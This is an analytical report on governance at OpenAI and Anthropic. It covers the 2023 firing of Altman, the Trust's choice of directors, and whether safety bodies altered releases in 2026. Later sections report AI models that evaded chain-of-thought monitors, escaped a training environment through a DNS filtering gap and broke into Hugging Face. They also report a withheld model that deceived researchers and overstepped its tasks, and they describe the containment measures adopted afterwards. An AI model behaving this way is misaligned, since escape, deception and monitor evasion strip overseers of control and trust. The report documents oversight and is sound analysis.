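Nobody inside the company was making the case against Altman. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever stayed off the internet for most of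 the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

### Was the nonprofit's control only nominal?

The directors fired Altman, but he was back within a week, and three of the four who had voted against him lost their seats. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) that the board had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". He argued that the directors who cared about safety had gone, along with leading researchers who shared their concerns. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

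The power had been difficult to use even before that week. Sutskever testified that he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors had left for unrelated reasons. Even then, only four of the six directors supported removing Altman, so replacing one of them with an ally of his would have produced a tie. In April 2023, Altman and Brockman had suggested that D'Angelo step down, first citing a conflict of interest and then communication problems. Toner saw these as excuses to remove a director who had become more active.

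On this view, the nonprofit had the formal power to fire the chief executive but needed the consent of OpenAI's staff and largest investor to make the firing last. Neither the staff nor the investor had a duty to put the mission first. The next board would also know that this board's decision had been reversed.

Fried's claim that safety suffered is harder to establish than the defeat. D'Angelo stayed on the board, which later added safety specialists. Researchers also had their own reasons for leaving. Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Judging whether the firing made OpenAI less safe would require knowing how Altman would have run it with the old directors still in place.

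The other reading is that the firing failed because of how the directors carried it out. They relied on a memo that nobody had checked properly. They named an interim chief executive who turned out not to support them, then replaced her within two days. They also accused Altman of dishonesty without giving 770 employees any evidence. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed", and thought this was because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters.

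Microsoft's behaviour is probably the best evidence for this reading. On Friday it promised to keep working with Murati, and by Monday it was offering to hire the whole company. This suggests that the board could still have won its support with a credible successor and a clear explanation. The staff might also have reacted differently if Murati had told them what she later told the court. Nobody can be sure, because Altman was popular and the loss to shareholders would have worried people however well the board explained itself.

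Supporters of this reading can also point to what the directors got in exchange for giving in. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman spent three and a half months off the board, and lawyers with access to the company's records examined the affair. When the review ended, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes were real but modest. The new board controlled the investigation and used the results to reinstate Altman as a director. The main evidence that the firing led to the new policies is their timing, and a fast-growing company might have adopted them anyway.

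What the firing shows depends largely on whether the directors could have prepared better. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". A full inquiry would have required interviews with executives who worked closely with Altman, and one of them might have warned him. If Sutskever was right, the board acted with the haste that WilmerHale criticised partly because it was weak, and a more careful board might never have reached a vote.

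That defence does not cover the period after Altman knew. The directors then had little left to hide from him, yet they still gave the staff no examples. They may have had legal worries. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). But because the directors stayed silent, the only detailed account employees had was Altman's.

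The nonprofit's control over who led OpenAI was more than nominal, but it depended on people who did not answer to the nonprofit. The board removed Altman as chief executive, he lost his board seat for months, and the company nearly broke up. Poor preparation does not fully explain the reversal, because even a well-run firing would have needed a large part of the staff to stay, and the nonprofit had no way to make them.

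### What the firing can and cannot prove about control over safety

The firing does not show that the nonprofit tried and failed to stop a dangerous product, because the directors were not voting on a model's release or a change to safety rules. ChatGPT was already public and the disputed GPT-4 test in India had already happened, and removing Altman would not have undone either.

The firing did show that the board depended on the chief executive for information, which weakens its control over releases. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Whatever its legal powers, a board cannot refuse a launch that it first hears about on Twitter. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, thought a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who skipped a safety review, even if the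 model later proved safe. He relied on facts that Musk's side had asked him to assume, but his point about boards holds without them, because directors who overlook a skipped review will find it harder to learn about the next one.

The staff revolt is a poor guide to what would happen if the board delayed a model, and a delay could succeed even though the firing failed. Employees would keep their leader and their jobs, and a delay of a few weeks would probably do little harm to the value of their shares. Microsoft would have much less reason to offer 770 people new jobs. Some staff might welcome the delay, including people like Campbell who signed the letter for safety reasons.

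It would be different if the chief executive refused to obey. The board's last resort would be to dismiss him, and it would face the same staff and investors as in 2023. Altman would have reason to doubt that the directors would risk firing him again. But they would be in a stronger legal position than in 2023, because OpenAI has since promised California's attorney general that the SSC can halt a release. Ignoring the committee would break that promise, even if 700 employees again signed a letter supporting him.

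## What have the owners' choices of directors shown since 2023?

Since Altman's return, OpenAI's nonprofit has rebuilt its own board, and Anthropic's trustees have chosen most of the company's directors. Outsiders can follow these choices more easily than anything else the two bodies have done since then.

The announcements prove that the trustees or the nonprofit used their power to appoint directors, but not that any safety decision changed as a result. A contested appointment would reveal more, because it would show that the trustees or the nonprofit wanted something managers did not. None has come to light. When Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, Anthropic quoted its president, Daniela Amodei, saying that his kind of judgment was "exactly what we seek on our board". Companies routinely praise new directors in press releases,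 so the quote is weak evidence that managers would have chosen him themselves. But if the founders would have picked the same people, the Trust's choices made little difference.

### The directors the Trust chose

| Director | Background | Joined | Left | Who chose the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | 22 May 2026 | The Trust, according to its chair |
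| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Still on the board in October 2026 | The Trust, according to Anthropic |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | 13 February 2026 | Still on the board in October 2026 | Probably the Trust, but disputed |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | Still on the board in October 2026 | The Trust, according to Anthropic |

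When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. A majority requires four of the seven directors, but the Trust had clearly appointed only three. The pseudonymous writer loops, who examined the company's charter, inferred that Liddell was the fourth, since stockholders had elected the other three directors. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first agreed. After a correction from another commentator, Zach Stein-Perlman, he decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

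loops's argument works only if stockholders elected Daniela Amodei, which is the very point Kingston came to doubt. If she was the fourth, the Trust's majority depended on one of the company's own founders, and the outsiders it had chosen never held more than three of the seven seats.

### Did the Trust get its majority late?

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the Trust would gain board seats as time passed and the company raised money. Kingston puts the final deadline for a majority at September 2027. The April 2026 announcement came about 17 months before that.

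The complaint about lateness concerns the steps before the deadline. Under the original plan, the Trust would eventually have chosen three of five directors. Just before Liddell joined, the board had five directors, but only Kreps and Hastings were publicly known to be the Trust's choices. Anthropic had raised tens of billions of dollars by then, so a shortage of funding probably didn't delay the third appointment.

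Anthropic's best reply is that it promised a majority by a certain date and delivered one early. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) also reports that the Trust gained the right to elect four directors only in February 2026. If so, the trustees completed their majority in about two months, which is quick for a company board. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, but it doesn't explain why the Trust had so few known appointees in 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic was already releasing powerful models.

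Kingston also noticed that Anthropic's page about the Trust still described the majority as in the future after April 2026. Someone reading only that page could not have told whether the Trust had gained the power to elect a majority or used it.

### Kreps's empty seat

Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, ending the Trust's announced majority after 38 days. loops presumed he had a conflict of interest. There is no sign that the trustees asked him to leave.

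The seat was still empty on 7 October, four and a half months later. If the six remaining directors had split evenly, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie as chief executive, but there is no evidence of such a split. loops thought the trustees "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

Finding a director for a company about to sell shares to the public takes time, particularly if many suitable people have ties to its customers or rivals. But trustees who expected a fight with management over a release would have had a strong reason to fill the seat quickly, so the delay is weak evidence that they didn't expect one.

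The Trust may not be entirely free to fill all four of its seats, either. Zinner reports that under the final prospectus, one of them requires additional approval.

### How independent are the trustees?

Zinner reports that the trustees choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and that they can renew their one-year terms indefinitely. A trustee who wants to stay therefore needs the other trustees' support, not management's.

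Management still has a say in who joins, because the trustees must consult the company first and Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic quoted him as saying his "conversations with Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had shown him how seriously the company took the challenges of AI. It makes sense for a future adviser to meet the people he will advise, but these conversations also give the founders a chance to discourage a candidate they don't want, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

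The membership has changed almost completely since the Trust began.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND, with a long interest in AI risk | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
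| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving, as chair |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

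The Trust has not had all five trustees since Matheny left. At times it has had only three, so two could outvote the third when choosing new trustees.

Matheny and Christiano were the founding trustees best known for their work on AI risk, and both had left before Anthropic announced Kreps, the first director in the table. Stein-Perlman, quoted by Kingston, said it would be "maybe quite concerning" if the two AI safety experts had left and similar experts had not replaced them. The later trustees came from security, law, economics and physics. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it intends the trustees to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees serving when it filed cover the last three areas well, but none made a career in AI safety.

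But a trustee's career is an imperfect guide to their views. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In January 2026 Anthropic pointed out that Cuéllar had helped lead a California working group on the most advanced AI models.

#### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar's case raises the most serious question about the trustees' independence. He became a trustee on 21 January 2026, planning to return to Stanford University that summer. On 4 August, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, linked the appointment to the company's disputes with the US government, including those over a Pentagon blacklist and export controls. His background in law and international affairs suited the job.

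The ban on equity is meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in Anthropic. A trustee who hopes to work there may have one anyway, since managers are less likely to hire someone who has made trouble for them. The Trust appointed Narasimhan in April and announced Bernanke on 9 July, less than four weeks before Cuéllar's new role became public. If Cuéllar was already discussing the job when the Trust made those choices, he should have stayed out of them. There is no evidence that he took part improperly, but a rule making trustees wait a year before joining the company would remove the doubt.

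Stubbs's connection to the company is much weaker. He advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI until shortly before his appointment, and The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he helped the faculty get access to several leading models, including Claude. He had therefore dealt with Anthropic on a customer's behalf, and this gave him no personal stake in its profits.

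### Is the Trust a safety body?

After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust's own explanations mostly support him. According to Anthropic, Shah said the Trust had appointed Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges". When Narasimhan joined, Shah said the Trust's task was to find directors who would balance the company's duties to stockholders with its public mission. He did not mention catastrophic risk or the release of dangerous models.

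None of the four directors in the table specializes in AI safety. This could matter when the board has to judge a technical claim, such as whether a test would reveal that a model was hiding its abilities. Directors who can't judge the test themselves have to trust the company's researchers or hire their own experts.

But experience of running large organisations is useful for safety too, since OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 partly because they handled the firing badly. Narasimhan has also overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry where companies have to prove a product is safe before selling it. That experience is more relevant to deciding whether to release an AI model than most business experience is.

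Mowshowitz is right about who the trustees and directors are, but their backgrounds can't show whether they would stop a release. A drug company executive might insist on more testing than an AI researcher who worries that a rival will release first.

### OpenAI's rebuilt board

In March 2024 the three-member board that had reinstated Altman returned him to the board and added three other directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined that June. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, joined in August, and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025.

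Most of these people had run or advised large organisations, much like the Trust's choices at Anthropic. Kolter was the exception, and he went on to chair the SSC. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that Simo, one of its overseers, would run its applications business. Anthropic later hired one of its own overseers as an executive too.

Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also joined the new company's board in October 2025, so the Foundation mostly chose its own directors to run the company's board. Outsiders can at least compare the directors that Anthropic's Trust selected with those that stockholders selected, but they can't make that comparison at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints every director and Altman sits on both boards.

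### Why did Paul Christiano join?

Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board and its SSC on 9 September 2026. Until 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten people, and then worked on AI safety for the US government.

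In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI systems might soon take over AI research and improve so fast that people would permanently lose control of them. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce it "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

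This statement is unusually blunt for a new director, which makes it harder to dismiss his appointment as symbolic. He also said that developers could help by "slowing development as necessary", so he might well support a delay. But he explicitly did not endorse OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his appointment alone is very little evidence of either.

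In his statement, Christiano explains why he accepted, but not who asked him. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, says the appointment followed a series of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The timing suggests that pressure over safety gave the board good reason to recruit a respected critic, but it is consistent with several accounts of who initiated the appointment.

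Kolter may have wanted another technical expert on his committee, managers may have wanted someone whose presence would reassure the public, or Christiano may have offered to help. Only the first explanation would clearly make the choice the nonprofit's idea, and even then Altman may have supported it. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took the risks. He had evidently formed a view of all three by the time he joined, so we can't tell from this remark who approached him first.

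Before Altman's firing, OpenAI considered Christiano and other safety experts as directors. Former director Tasha McCauley accused Altman of delaying that search. Three years later, Christiano joined a board on which Altman sits. If other directors insisted on appointing him, that would be evidence of their influence over who oversees safety. But nobody has reported a dispute, so it seems more likely that Altman had come to accept such an appointment.

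He also arrived too late to affect the release of Astra, which OpenAI had deployed the week before. He still advises the government, but it can no longer use his help in its work on OpenAI or its evaluations of models, because his new role requires him to stay out of both.

### Has either owner removed anyone?

Neither OpenAI's nonprofit nor Anthropic's Trust has publicly removed a director or a chief executive since November 2023. Altman and Dario Amodei still run their companies. Kreps resigned, and Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025 after a congressional committee released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Simo gave up her oversight role to take an executive job.

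These departures don't rule out pressure from the other directors or the trustees, because a resignation can follow a private request to leave. The trustees can also part with a fellow trustee more quietly, by letting a one-year term expire. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", but didn't say whether either had wanted another. Both praised the company's leaders as they left.

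## Has OpenAI's nonprofit or its safety committee changed a release?

OpenAI slowed or held back several models in 2025 and 2026. In each case where the model is publicly known, the company cited its own rules, its researchers' concerns or a security failure. The best evidence that the safety committee changed a release is its chair Zico Kolter's testimony that it had sometimes caused delays. He does not seem to have named the models in public.

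### Before the safety committee

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley both testified that nobody told the nonprofit's board about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 in advance. Their matching accounts are good evidence that the nonprofit had no influence on the launch. Even if they had been told, the directors might have allowed it, since OpenAI first presented ChatGPT as a research preview.

McCauley agreed that the early test of GPT-4 in India had gone out without review by a joint safety board, which was separate from the nonprofit's board. A delay by the safety board would have shown that an internal check worked, but not that the nonprofit had influence. The nonprofit's directors could have asked why there was no review, but only if they knew there hadn't been one.

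Altman is alleged to have falsely reported that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Such a report could have reduced the nonprofit's influence more, because directors who believe a model has passed its review have little reason to delay it.

OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, six months after Altman's firing. Altman was one of its first members, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September the company made it an independent oversight committee under Kolter, without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It also said the SSC had reviewed the test results for o1, a new model, and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch. OpenAI did not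 say the review had changed anything.

### How OpenAI decides on a release now

The procedure has four main steps:

1. Staff test the model against the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. If it reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.
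2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards.
3. Altman, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The SSC reviews the decision. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it can ask for more evidence, delay the release or halt it.

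The SSC's power to intervene is clearest at the fourth step. It can also act earlier by requiring changes to safety procedures, and it receives reports on models after their release.

Accounts differ on whether the committee has to approve each model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders make the decision and the committee "provides oversight". According to a TechCrunch report reprinted by Ammon News, the committee has the final say on releases. Both can be true if the committee can stop any model but doesn't have to approve every one. Kolter mentioned a final review by the committee in his testimony, which suggests that it examines at least some models shortly before launch.

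The committee's role in training decisions is less clear. In 2024 OpenAI gave the SSC oversight of both model development and releases, but explicitly gave it the power to delay only releases. Most of the 2026 decisions were about training, and the people who can stop a training run quickly are employees. Under rules OpenAI described in August 2026, a serious alert from its monitoring system goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

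In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed further checks. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review the case for each training run, and any of them could veto it. The reviewers would include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

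These arrangements are sensible for an emergency, because the SSC, which is chaired by a university professor, can't meet within half an hour. But they mean that staff are more likely than the SSC to order a sudden pause in training. The committee could still have influenced the pause if it had insisted on the alert system beforehand.

### What Zico Kolter has said

In an interview shortly after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, Kolter said the SSC could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

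Kolter's refusal to answer is not evidence either way. If he answered "never" whenever that was true, people could infer from a refusal that it was not true. A chair who wants to keep the committee's decisions private therefore has to refuse in both cases.

He also said that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. This means the SSC had the power to delay models from 2024 onwards, well before the agreements made its authority widely known.

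Kolter went further in Musk's lawsuit, testifying that the SSC had sometimes delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. Such a request can change a release date without a formal refusal, and managers might describe the delay as time to finish their tests.

This testimony is evidence from a named source, and Kolter is in a better position to know than almost anyone. But without model names or dates, outsiders can't check whether managers were already planning to collect the extra data.

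The lawsuit's trial ended in May 2026, so Kolter can't have been talking about the decisions on Astra that summer. He could have meant an earlier delay, in 2025, when Altman indefinitely postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* explains that he delayed it because, once its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are out, "they can't be pulled back". The SSC may have asked for that delay, but managers had an obvious reason to be careful with a release they could not reverse.

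By 10 September 2026, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security failures, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his views on them.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Staff matter because a committee without its own experts has to rely on the company's tests, and requesting more data helps only if someone can evaluate it.

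### The slowdown of Astra on 7 August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

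The trigger was internal tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself, and said it would have government agencies test the model.

OpenAI published the announcement in its own name and did not mention the SSC or the Foundation. It said it reached its conclusion "last night", so managers went from the finding to a public slowdown in about a day. The SSC could have held an urgent call, but it would have had little time to change anyone's mind.

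The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which explains most of the decision. It may not explain all of it, because OpenAI only suspected at that point that Astra was Critical, and someone chose to act before the tests were conclusive. That could have been the SSC, but a careful manager would also act on a strong suspicion.

OpenAI employees said at a security conference earlier that week that staff had already begun to slow down, according to Axios. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

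### The training pause announced on 18 August

Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The company said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

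The pause probably began well before OpenAI announced it. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, says the company paused certain training for two weeks after the break-in. The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July. The pause may therefore have started before the Astra finding of early August, even though OpenAI announced it later. Any attempt to connect the pause to an SSC meeting would have to cover July as well as August.

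OpenAI again described these as the company's own decisions and did not mention the SSC or the Foundation. But its safety framework explains this case less well than it explains the 7 August slowdown. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its monitoring had focused on the runs it thought most dangerous and had not covered all training that involved tool use. The new rules were stricter, so someone had decided that following the old ones was not enough, which is a judgment the SSC has the power to make.

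Managers had a strong reason to make the decision themselves, however, because their models had just broken into another company. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each kind of work before letting it restart. This looks like an ordinary engineering response to a security failure, and the company would have needed one whatever its directors thought.

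Competition gave OpenAI reasons both to slow down and to keep going. Axios reported that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing. If OpenAI slowed down, it risked falling behind, but looking more careful than its main rival may have been useful with a share sale approaching.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

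### Astra's release on 3 September

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the first of its models to do so. It said it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release", but that its safeguards were now good enough. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

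OpenAI supported its decision by comparing Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave each model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

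Astra had also become harder to monitor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of Astra's system card (the company's report on its tests of a model). OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. Astra could control that text better than Sol could, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. A committee might reasonably have wanted more time to investigate this, or it might have accepted OpenAI's reply that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. The overview does not say what the SSC thought or whether it had reviewed the model.

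If TechCrunch was right that the SSC had the final say, the committee chose not to stop Astra, agreeing with managers, who wanted to release it. Any influence it had was more likely over the conditions of the release. OpenAI initially gave Astra's most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

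Those limits resemble the "mitigations" Kolter had described, but the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for a Critical model anyway. Managers could also have copied Anthropic, which had released a safer version of its most capable hacking model in June. OpenAI was under commercial pressure to launch quickly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models that week.

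### The halt from 20 September to 1 October

Altman was considering a slowdown before OpenAI next stopped training. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September he had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. The discussion followed resignations, public warnings from former researchers and further disclosures about models escaping their test environments.

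On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. It had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September and, in its incident report, tied it to the escape five days earlier. Only hours before the announcement, the company had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. A reader who had only the announcement would probably have wrongly inferred from the timing that this behaviour caused the halt.

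OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon attributed the statement to the company and did not mention any role for the SSC or the Foundation. The escape is the best explanation for the pause, since engineers could not safely keep using an environment with a known hole in it. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but White House pressure is an unlikely cause because President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training might have freed some capacity for customers, but there is no evidence that this was the reason.

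One possible link between this case and the committee is Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC on 9 September, eleven days before the halt. He had said that developers should slow down when necessary, and he may have argued for a stricter response. But the escape happened on the day the halt began, so it explains the decision much better than his appointment does.

OpenAI described its later safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use by staff and release to the public. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures directly address the failure of 20 September, which fits the view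 that OpenAI stopped training to repair its containment.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was still paused, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. It had been preparing to launch the model in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar described the launch as cancelled, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as delayed.

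This is the clearest change to a release in 2026, because outsiders know roughly what the company had planned and whom it credited for the change. OpenAI said on 28 September that it was acting on concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

There is no sign that managers resisted the researchers' concerns, though if they did, the researchers might have gone to the SSC, and it might have insisted on holding the model back. A senior manager responsible for safety publicly defended the decision, and Altman himself was calling for a slowdown. If the researchers had already persuaded management, the SSC had no decision to change.

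### How strong is the link to the committee?

All of the 2026 decisions get the lowest evidence grade, "inferred from timing". Two of them came soon after Christiano joined the SSC. Even the lowest grade is too high for the others, because there is no public record of a committee meeting or briefing shortly before them.

| Decision | Possible link to the SSC or Foundation | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
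| Delays to unnamed models, before the trial ended in May 2026 | Kolter testified that the SSC's requests for data caused them | Attributed by a named source |
| Delay of the downloadable model, 2025 | It falls within the period Kolter could have meant | Inferred from timing, at most |
| Slowdown of Astra, 7 August 2026 | The SSC's general oversight | Inferred from timing, at most |
| Training pause announced on 18 August 2026 | The SSC's general oversight | Inferred from timing, at most |
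| Release of Astra with limits, 3 September 2026 | TechCrunch reported that the SSC has the final say on releases | Inferred from timing, at most |
| Halt to training and evaluation, 20 September 2026 | Christiano had joined the SSC 11 days earlier | Inferred from timing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 28 September 2026 | Christiano had joined the SSC 19 days earlier | Inferred from timing |

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has also given a different explanation for the summer's slowdowns. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published the day Christiano joined, he wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop unsafe systems "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". Lehane was trying to persuade lawmakers that OpenAI takes its own rules seriously, so he had a reason to credit those rules. Still, his explanation fits the 7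 August slowdown well. It fits the longer training pause less well, because OpenAI had said that its existing framework was not enough.

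## Has Anthropic's Trust changed a release?

The best evidence that the Trust influenced a release is a 2026 Financial Times report that the trustees had encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Unlike Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI, the report identifies the model, but it relies on one unnamed person close to the talks.

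The claim about Anthropic is also more modest. Kolter said that the SSC's requests for data caused delays at OpenAI, whereas the unnamed person said only that Anthropic's trustees encouraged a decision that managers may already have made.

### How the trustees hear about a new model

The available information about the formal channels comes from Anthropic and people who have worked for it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain board actions, so a release that managers approve by themselves might not require notice.

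Before going ahead with a release, Anthropic has also sent the trustees a Capability Report, which assesses the model's dangerous capabilities, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections against them. The reports are probably more useful than the legal notice because they are about the model itself. But they contain the company's own account of its tests, and if they arrive after managers have decided to launch, the trustees have little time to change anyone's mind.

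In January 2026 Anthropic said that the Trust advises the board and the company's leaders on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. In July it called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". A check sounds stronger than advice, which managers can ignore. But the trustees have no formal veto over releases, so any check has to work through persuasion or the directors they elect. Kahn reports that the trustees' advice particularly concerns AI's risks and its effects on society, so a model that can break into computers would be an obvious subject.

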